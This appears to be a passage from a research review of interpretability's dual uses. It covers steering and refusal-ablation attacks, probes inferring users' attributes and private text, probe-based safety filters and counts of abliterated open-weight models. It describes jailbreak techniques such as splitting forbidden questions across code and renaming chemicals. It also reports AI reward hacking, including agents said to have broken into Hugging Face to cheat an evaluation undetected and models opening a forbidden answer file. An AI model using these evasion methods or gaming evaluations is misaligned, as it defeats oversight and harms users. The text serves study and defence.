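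In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they added simple jailbreak wording, some vectors raised compliance by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. The direction of the change did not always match the meaning of the trait. For example, a vector for hostility to LGBTQ people made models refuse more, while one for self-awareness made them refuse less.

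The two groups disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues found that vectors were more dangerous the more they pointed away from the refusal direction. In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with that direction explained at least 85% of the variation in results on one jailbreak test, and the relationship was steepest in the largest model. Removing the overlapping part of a vector also reduced its effect on safety. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no similarity between their harmful features and a known refusal direction, and concluded that overlap could not explain the effect.

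The two studies tested different vectors, so both results may be right. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so overlap with one refusal direction cannot explain the harm done by random steering. The existence of several refusal directions may explain some of it. Developers can measure the overlap to quickly catch some dangerous vectors, but a vector with little overlap may still be unsafe.

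Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and retesting the steered model before release. In a preliminary experiment, including harmful requests in the data used to build the compliance vector reduced the loss of safety while keeping the benefit. None of these studies measured harm to users of a real product. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, so a developer who avoids steering still has to run the same tests.

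### What the finding added to fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made it marginally easier to remove refusals from open-weight models, but argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing such models, because people already knew that fine-tuning could do the same. They also warned that the danger could become significant as models improved, and that policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were.

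Weakening a model's refusals was already cheap before Arditi and colleagues published their method. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on fine-tuning that reduced refusals in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could alter a model of the same size for less than $5, perhaps a fortieth of the cost. The saving of less than $200 per model would hardly matter to someone planning a serious crime. It would matter more to a hobbyist who alters 100 models, since the bill would fall from about $20,000 to $500.

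The method also required less preparation. Fine-tuning a model to comply usually requires examples of harmful answers, which someone has to write, generate or find. Arditi and colleagues needed only harmful requests and did not have to train the model. This advantage has since shrunk. *Fool's Gold* describes a newer form of fine-tuning that works from a single prompt and preserves the model's usefulness, as well as a method that removes parts of the network without looking for a refusal direction.

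It is less clear whether this method preserves a model's quality better than fine-tuning does. The altered models kept nearly all of their general ability, but earlier researchers had reported that fine-tuning could also remove refusals with little damage. TruthfulQA scores fell with both methods.

The interpretability finding probably gave little extra help to a determined person with some technical skill. It gave more to people with less skill or patience, and to anyone who wanted to alter many models quickly. The paper's argument about risk applies better to the determined person than to a large number of casual users. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running a model, so the memory saved by avoiding it may grow with model size, although forms of fine-tuning that use less memory limit the difference.

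### Defences for open weights

Researchers also used the same finding to design a defense. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) is based on the observation that ordinary refusals are short and similar, which may be why refusal depends so much on one direction. The researchers fine-tuned models on longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the subject, clearly decline, and explain the ethical reason. They then tried to remove refusal from the retrained models.

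| Retrained model | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack | MMLU before attack | MMLU after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Ordinary versions of these models lost most of their safety under the same attack. The attack also damaged two of the retrained models more than it did the models that Arditi and colleagues altered, so an attacker would get less compliance from a more damaged model. But these are small models tested against only one kind of attack, and the results do not show that longer refusals would survive fine-tuning or the newer attacks that target several directions.

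*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses the attack in training. The researchers remove the refusal direction at random while the model learns to refuse, so that it has to develop other ways of refusing. Updating the direction as the model changed proved unstable, but a direction calculated once in advance was enough to improve the model's safety. The method is a direct defensive product of interpretability research because it requires locating refusal inside the model. Part of its value, though, is in countering an attack that the same research made easier.

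A different defence is meant to work even after somebody removes the refusals. Researchers have found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Fool's Gold* builds on this finding and proposes that a model that no longer refuses could still be made to give the attacker deceptive answers. This defence would have to avoid deceiving legitimate users, such as a security researcher who removes refusals to study malicious code.

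Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive any further change to the weights. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat this defence and others like it, and an attacker who has the weights can keep trying new methods indefinitely.

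Steering a model or removing its refusals cannot recover knowledge it never learned, so filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data avoids the problem of protecting a refusal. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

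The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker who can find the right documents may only need the model to interpret them. Filtering also requires a developer to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, and it cannot fix a model that is already public. It is best suited to harms that depend on rare technical knowledge. Writing a scam email doesn't require such knowledge, and removing what a model does need for the task would also make it worse at writing ordinary emails.

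## Experiments on reading user attributes and private text from activations

Someone who can read a model's activations may be able to recover the exact words of a user's private text. They may also be able to infer facts the user never stated, such as age or income, though these inferences can be wrong.

### Probes for age, gender, education and class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, a chatbot that shows people what the model has inferred about them. It runs on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The researchers could not find real conversations labelled with user attributes, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user was, for example, an older adult or someone with little money. They then trained linear probes on the model's residual stream to identify the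 user's category.

The best probes identified age correctly in 98% of conversations held back from training, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%. Some of that accuracy could come from stereotypes, since a model playing a teenager may exaggerate how teenagers talk, so the researchers also tested the gender probe on real comments by 3,044 Reddit users. Its average accuracy across men and women (balanced accuracy) was 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

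Chen and colleagues used a second set of probes to find directions for steering the model. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and steered the model towards opposite descriptions of the user. GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which description in 93% to 100% of cases. Some of the changes affected the information in the answers as well as their tone. For example, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights.

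Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns of conversation, 78% of the probes' predictions of age, gender and education matched what participants had reported. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

Five of the nineteen participants felt uncomfortable seeing the inferences, and seven worried about privacy, including three who feared targeted advertising. Most still wanted to see them, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which lowered her trust in the chatbot. Sixteen participants were students or researchers, so the results are weak evidence of how the wider public would react.

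### Inference from text alone

A person who has a user's text can infer a great deal about the user without access to a model's internals. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of the writers, including location, income and relationship status. In one illustrative example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

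GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its top three guesses was correct for 95.2%. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Using the models cost about 1/100 as much and took 1/240 as long as using human readers would.

Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves and scored the models only on labels they were fairly sure about, 1,066 out of a possible 4,160. GPT-4 therefore did well mainly on facts that a careful human reader could also work out, and these rates do not apply to every attribute of an arbitrary Reddit user.

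Anonymising the text gave limited protection. Slang and other clues remained after a commercial tool removed explicit references to places, so GPT-4 could still infer writers' locations with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. Refusals gave even less protection, since Meta's models never declined to profile the writers and Google's declined most often, at 10.7% of requests.

### What internal access adds

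GPT-4's results aren't directly comparable with TalkTuner's because the two studies used different models, texts and labels. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing several ways of getting the same information from the same Llama 2 model.

| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the user's message | 48% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| Question in a system message | 49% | 69% | 60% | 58% |
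| Model completes a sentence about the user | 60% | 86% | 45% | 77% |
| Probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

When the user asked the question about gender, the model refused to guess in 88% of conversations. In one case examined with the logit lens, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. A probe can therefore detect an inference that training discourages the model from stating.

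The advantage of internal access is smaller than it appears in the table, because the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none. A classifier trained on the text might have closed much of the gap. An operator could also send the text to a stronger model that answers such questions more readily. For anyone who already has the text, probes mostly just save computation, since the model computes its activations anyway while it answers and a linear probe for another attribute adds very little.

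### Probes that find personal data

Probes are also useful for protecting customers because they take little compute. In 2025 the Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system the two companies built. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main model. A probe then uses the small model's sparse autoencoder features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

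To avoid training on customers' personal data, the team trained the probes on artificial examples and then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features generalized better to the real messages than probes that read the activations directly. Several earlier comparisons had found no such advantage for sparse autoencoders.

Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96% for its best probe for detecting personal data, compared with 51% when the same Llama model answered a written prompt. F1 is a measure of accuracy that falls when a detector misses personal data or raises false alarms. Goodfire says in its research post that the probe cost 10 to 500 times less than larger prompted models with comparable performance, but gives the range as 15 to 500 times on its customer page.

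Activations were not essential here either, since a smaller language model the team fine-tuned for the task found as many items as the probe when matches had to be exact, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire's argument for probes is that one model can support many of them, so a company can add a category without retraining the existing probes or running another model.

An operator could use the same labels to collect addresses instead of deleting them. New categories are also easy to add, which helps both uses. Nothing technical limits new probes to personal data that a company wants to remove, so an operator could also build one to detect signs of debt or loneliness.

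### Emotion, health and identity

Probes can already detect emotion. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) used 400,000 short texts to study where language models represent it. The signal appeared in early layers, was strongest before the last layer, and remained detectable hundreds of tokens later. The study concerned the emotion a text expresses, which may differ from what its author feels. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text alone. An operator with access to such conversations may not need activations to infer these things.

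*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the highest accuracies. An earlier study, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), trained probes on conversations that users opened by introducing themselves, with or without stating their demographics. Holmov and colleagues trained broadly similar probes on prompts with an added cue about the user. The probes covered 13 attributes, including income, political orientation and emotional state, in three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored 0.98 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) on prompts like these, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

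Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. These scores measure how well the probes predict each model's own answers about users, not whether those answers are true, because the researchers obtained the labels by asking each model multiple-choice questions about the person in the conversation. Someone who can already ask those questions and read the answer probabilities would get answers faster with such a probe but learn little new.

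All three models also represented the user by default as male, European, middle-income, apolitical and calm. These defaults were weak, except for the assumption that the user meant no harm. A male default might help explain why TalkTuner was less accurate for women, though Chen and colleagues used an older model. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could misuse their method to profile people. They say nobody should use it to make decisions about individuals, partly because its inferences may be wrong or stereotyped.

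A wrong inference can still affect the answers a person gets. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested whether identity cues change the factual knowledge encoded in Llama-3.3-70B or only its answers. The best probes for this knowledge were 86% to 87% accurate whatever the user's identity, although the model's answers varied. If the same is true of TalkTuner's model, it may still have encoded the existence of direct flights to Hawaii even though its output stated otherwise.

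A reference to Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap" may shift a model's recommendations towards a demographic stereotype, and interpretability can help to correct this. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an internal signal whose size tracks the shift. Suppressing the signal worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces inferences about users to individual neurons, though on examples it describes as relatively contrived. It notes that users may want to see or adjust what a model infers about them. Companies could also use this knowledge to strengthen personalisation without telling customers.

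### Why activations can determine the text

Individual parts of a transformer discard information, so many researchers assumed that different texts could produce the same activations. If so, nobody could be certain which text had produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue that different texts almost never produce the same activations. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

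A model with a single weight θ shows the idea. Suppose that it turns one prompt into the number θ² and another into 2θ. The results coincide only if

θ² − 2θ = 0,

which requires θ to be exactly 0 or 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of taking either value, so the two prompts almost certainly get different numbers.

For a real model, let r(s; θ) be the final activation vector at the last token of prompt s, where θ now stands for all the weights. The squared distance between the vectors for two prompts is

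D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

Under the paper's assumptions, D is regular enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a negligibly small set of them. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the prompts. They also prove that ordinary training has zero probability of moving the weights into the negligible set. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

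The proof covers transformers that read text from left to right, start from random weights and train for a finite number of steps of limited size. It also assumes their components are mathematically smooth. Someone could deliberately break the result, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The proof also doesn't cover weights stored with low precision.

Computers round every number, so the theorem needs to be tested on actual models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same final vector. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620 apart. They also found no collisions in low-precision versions of several models.

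### Recovering the exact prompt

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits the activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the remaining difficulty is finding that prompt efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues developed a method that recovered every token in their tests on short prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Tokens recovered | Average time |
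|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 seconds |

A tenth of the GPT-2 prompts were random tokens, so the method was not just guessing likely sentences. It requires the activations at every position in one layer and a copy of the model that produced them. In principle, the final vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but the researchers left efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

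Time also limits the method. If it kept taking 55 seconds per token on Llama-3.1-8B, a 5,000-token conversation would take about three days on the single processor used in the tests. That would be too slow for reading everyone's messages but acceptable to someone who wants one valuable document. The three-day estimate is rough because the time per token may change with length. Faster methods may also follow.

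### Who could hold the activations

Reconstructing text from activations matters when someone has the activations but not the text. A company that runs a chatbot normally receives its customers' text, so it gains nothing by reconstructing it. Split inference is different. To keep the text on the user's device, a phone or laptop runs the first layers of a model and sends only the activations to a remote server, which runs the rest. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) develops ways to reconstruct the input from activations deep in the network, which suggests that this arrangement may not keep the text private. It also tests four defences, including rounding the activations and adding noise to the input. Any such defence has to leave the server enough information to produce a good answer.

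The paper considers an outside auditor as another possible attacker. An auditor allowed to inspect activations but not customers' messages could train a separate model on similar text to reconstruct the messages. This complicates the case for giving auditors deeper access, because withholding the text alone would not protect customers' privacy.

Nikolaou and colleagues also say private text could be exposed through leaked caches, computing systems shared by several parties, and services that return internal vectors to customers. Their experiments started from activations, but a real cache stores vectors derived from activations, so they did not test how easily an attacker could use a leaked one. Interpretability teams create a further risk if they save activations from customers' conversations to train probes or sparse autoencoders, because the messages could be recovered from those activations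 even after the originals were deleted.

Withholding activations may not protect private text if a service reveals detailed output probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that these probabilities can carry all the information in the model's final activation vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof to output probabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues note that, in practice, methods that work from outputs usually recover text only approximately.

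### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Staab and colleagues conclude that all eight attributes in their study qualify, because someone could combine them with other information to identify the writer. On that reading, a company that uses a probe to infer a customer's income is handling personal data even if the customer never mentioned money.

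The legal status of activations is less settled. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this opinion does not cover activations, which they call "the prompt in disguise". They argue that companies storing or transmitting activations should have the same legal duties as if they held the user's text, and say regulators have not yet fully dealt with the problem.

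## Measured safety benefits of the same methods

A company that can infer a customer's age from activations can use the same kind of probe to detect when someone wants help building a weapon. Developers can already detect this by having a second language model read the conversation. The safety benefit of internal access is therefore whatever a probe adds to that method by catching more attacks, raising fewer false alarms or costing less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a comparison of the two methods in January 2026.

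### Anthropic's weapons filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier filter, which used text alone, increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The filter also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past this design, in which one classifier read only the user's message and another read only the model's answer. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program, or have the model refer to chemicals by the names of foods, so that neither the message nor the answer looked dangerous on its own.

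Anthropic's first remedy also used only text, with a single classifier that read the question and answer together. This made the filter harder to defeat but used 50% more compute. The researchers then added a smaller classifier that read every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations.

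The probe was hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the answer as the model writes it. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and the probe should not learn to flag their openings. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm. They then weighted each position in the training loss by a softmax of the averaged scores, which makes higher-scoring positions count more.

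If the averaged scores at four points in an exchange are −3, −3, −2 and 4, the last point gets 99.6% of the weight. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, while in a harmless exchange almost the entire penalty comes from the confident false alarm at the last point.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and better than a classifier a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two methods tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

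Anthropic then paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of serious vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Filter | Computing cost, relative to older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
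| One text classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Most of the benefit from the probe is lower cost, and simple arithmetic accounts for it. In the version with two text classifiers, the small one was responsible for about 77% of the cost. The larger one read roughly 10% of traffic and accounted for the remaining 6.4 of the 27.8 points. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on only 5.5% of traffic. That leaves

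6.4 × 5.5/10 = 3.5 points,

which matches the reported total.

There is much less evidence that the probe makes the filter harder to defeat. At the rate for the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed during the project. The vulnerability rate fell by about half when one text classifier began to read both sides of the conversation, an improvement that required no access to the model's internals.

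The probe did not reduce refusals either. Cunningham and colleagues found that the version with the probe refused 0.05% of requests and the version with two text classifiers refused 0.036%, or 500 and 360 per million. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, and nobody has reported how many of the refusals were mistakes.

A filter that costs less to run still improves safety, because a developer is more likely to run it on every conversation. Potts wrote in 2025 that he had no success story for interpretability in safety, and this system is a good candidate for one. Anthropic tested it on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company already uses probes as guardrails. But the gain comes mostly from linear probes,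 so the system is weak evidence about the value of more recent and ambitious interpretability research.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

Requests for help with a cyberattack are hard to separate from legitimate ones, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with three Gemini models that read the same prompts as text.

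Long prompts caused the most trouble. A user can paste in a large body of code with one harmful request somewhere inside it, and a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt may miss the request. Suppose that a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, that every other token scores −1, and that the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. With 900 other tokens, the average is

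(100 × 10 − 900 × 1)/1,000 = 0.1,

and the probe catches the request. With 99,900 other tokens, the average falls to −0.99 and the request gets through.

Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is that some token will score highly by accident. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares this design with a simple averaging probe and with the Gemini models. In the table, the ordinary prompts are short coding requests, and the rewritten attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

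| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
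| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a Gemini classifier. It beat Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks but did much worse on rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues combine the results into one error score that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04%, Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. They write that one of the other probes outperforms all the language models, but in their table that probe scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro.

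Small differences in false-alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, a million prompts would contain 100 of them. The selected probe would catch about 91, but it would also flag roughly 7,000 ordinary prompts, so about one alarm in 78 would be a real attack. Flash would catch the same number of attacks with about 3,000 false alarms.

A developer can reduce this problem by trusting the probe only when its score is very high or very low and sending uncertain cases to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic's experiments also support this approach, although Anthropic studied different threats and monitored answers as well as questions.

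Finding a good probe design also took less human effort than one might expect. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, to search for new designs. It found one with an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe. Neither design needed long prompts in its training data. Including them would have made training 22 times as expensive.

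Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The figures above come from test sets, not from the deployed probes, and the researchers suspect some of the test labels are wrong. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes are therefore most useful against people who reuse known tricks or do not disguise what they want.

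### Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help detect harmful intent in unfamiliar settings. An ordinary probe could fail there because it had learned accidental patterns in its training examples, but an SAE feature that matched a human concept might still work. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test in which they trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tried them on prompts of a different kind. The SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes, which the researchers said performed very well and needed little compute.

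The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. One member said the decision also reflected failures on other tasks, such as making a model forget selected knowledge, and signs that SAEs miss some features and detect others unreliably. The team now calls its approach pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they solve practical problems. The Gemini probes fit that description, and four of the people behind the SAE report worked on them.

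*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. On average across many datasets, probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes, even in difficult conditions such as when training examples were scarce. Simpler methods achieved similar results to SAEs in finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, where SAEs had at first looked more promising. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the DeepMind report, so the studies are not fully independent.

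In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they wanted SAEs to succeed and repeatedly saw encouraging results, which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. A safety benefit measured only against a weak baseline, or against none, may disappear in the same way.

A possible cause is that SAEs do not find the concepts a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but the result makes it risky to treat the absence of a "deception" feature as a sign that a model is honest. Poor recovery is less of an obstacle to misuse. *The Rogue Scalpel* showed that steering with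 a mislabelled feature can still weaken a model's refusals.

SAEs do worst in these tests when researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, which is all an ordinary probe needs. Goodfire's personal-data detector for Rakuten is a partial exception because SAE features did help, but that was one narrow task and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, as when Bhalla and colleagues searched preference data for lessons its makers had not intended.

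### Cheating and hidden goals

Filters for weapons and cyberattacks guard against misuse by users. Probes might also catch misbehavior by the model itself, which is closer to what safety researchers originally wanted from interpretability. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by finding the answers instead of solving the problem.

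Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect the behaviour efficiently as it happens. The post opens with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. A forum post, *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, argues that monitoring the models' internals would not have resolved that incident. Even an accurate probe can stop such an incident only if the developer is running it on those agents and can shut them down in time.

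Goodfire has since used such signals to discourage cheating during training. Booth describes a November 2026 experiment in which models had to solve mathematics puzzles and were told not to open a file of answers they could access. Under ordinary training, which rewarded success, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says its technique, which also rewards a model for reaching the answer in the right way, sharply reduces this cheating.

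As with Goodfire's earlier work on hallucinations, researchers can check the outcome without relying on the probe, because they can observe whether the model opens the file. Goodfire expects internal signals to be easier to read in larger models, but so far it has tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

Interpretability's role in testing models before release is less settled. Researchers have practised for these tests with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. SAEs appeared to help in an early game. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a review of new research, they served largely to search the training data, which contained documents that pointed to the goal. An investigator with the same data and an ordinary semantic search tool might have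 found the goal without looking inside the model.

The review is more positive about NLAs, a newer method that interprets a model's activations in words. NLAs succeeded in an audit without access to the training data, so their success cannot have come from finding incriminating documents there. The method takes a lot of compute because interpreting a single activation requires generating a good deal of text. The reviewer thinks NLAs should already be used in examinations before release, but only to generate hypotheses that investigators then confirm in another way. A misleading interpretation would then waste an investigator's time but would not by itself determine whether a model passes.

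### Who can check the results

Almost all the favourable numbers come from organisations that built or sell the tools. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's filter, but the published rates come from Anthropic's own programme. The paid participants in that programme did not defeat the version with two text classifiers across the whole range of questions, but expert attackers outside it found ways to do so with automated tools. The low rates in the table therefore depend on who was attacking as much as on the filter.

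Customers of a closed model cannot repeat the measurements without access to its activations, so they have to trust the provider's account of what its probes detect. Researchers can test the same probe designs on open-weight models, and a company that runs such a model can install its own probes.

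## Safeguard-removed models in public circulation

Safeguard-removed models are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. When the alteration removes an internal direction, people informally call the model "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Experiments have shown how easily people can weaken an open-weight model's refusals, but they don't measure how many people do so outside the laboratory. Evidence about that comes from public platforms, journalists' tests, demonstrations for politicians and scattered reports of misuse.

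### Counts of altered models

Most counts of safeguard-removed models come from Hugging Face, where users write the names and descriptions of their own models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* both count models listed there as abliterated. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, gives its own figure. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers every method of removing safeguards and separates original models from compressed copies, which need less memory. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest definition, counting any model without safeguards.

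| Date | Counter | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WXXI News | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| Published August 2025 | Lin and colleagues | All models without safeguards | 11,598 |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs | Original models altered by any method | 3,471 |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
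| September 2026 | NCITE | Abliterated models | Over 5,000 |
| After July 2026 | CBS News | Abliterated models | Over 8,000 |

These numbers do not form a single series, and NCITE's September figure is lower than NPR's for May. The best evidence of growth is NPR's own comparison, which shows a tenfold increase since 2024.

That increase probably overstates the number of different models. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. At the same ratio, NPR's 6,000 listings would represent about 1,800 original models (6,000/3.4).

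Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored and looked for others with links to them or to harmful training data. They then tested a random sample of 84, all of which proved to be uncensored. But their figure is also high because they count base models as uncensored. Base models have learned to predict text and have never had safety training. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, was a base model from the French company Mistral that had no safeguards to remove.

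### Why downloads do not measure harm

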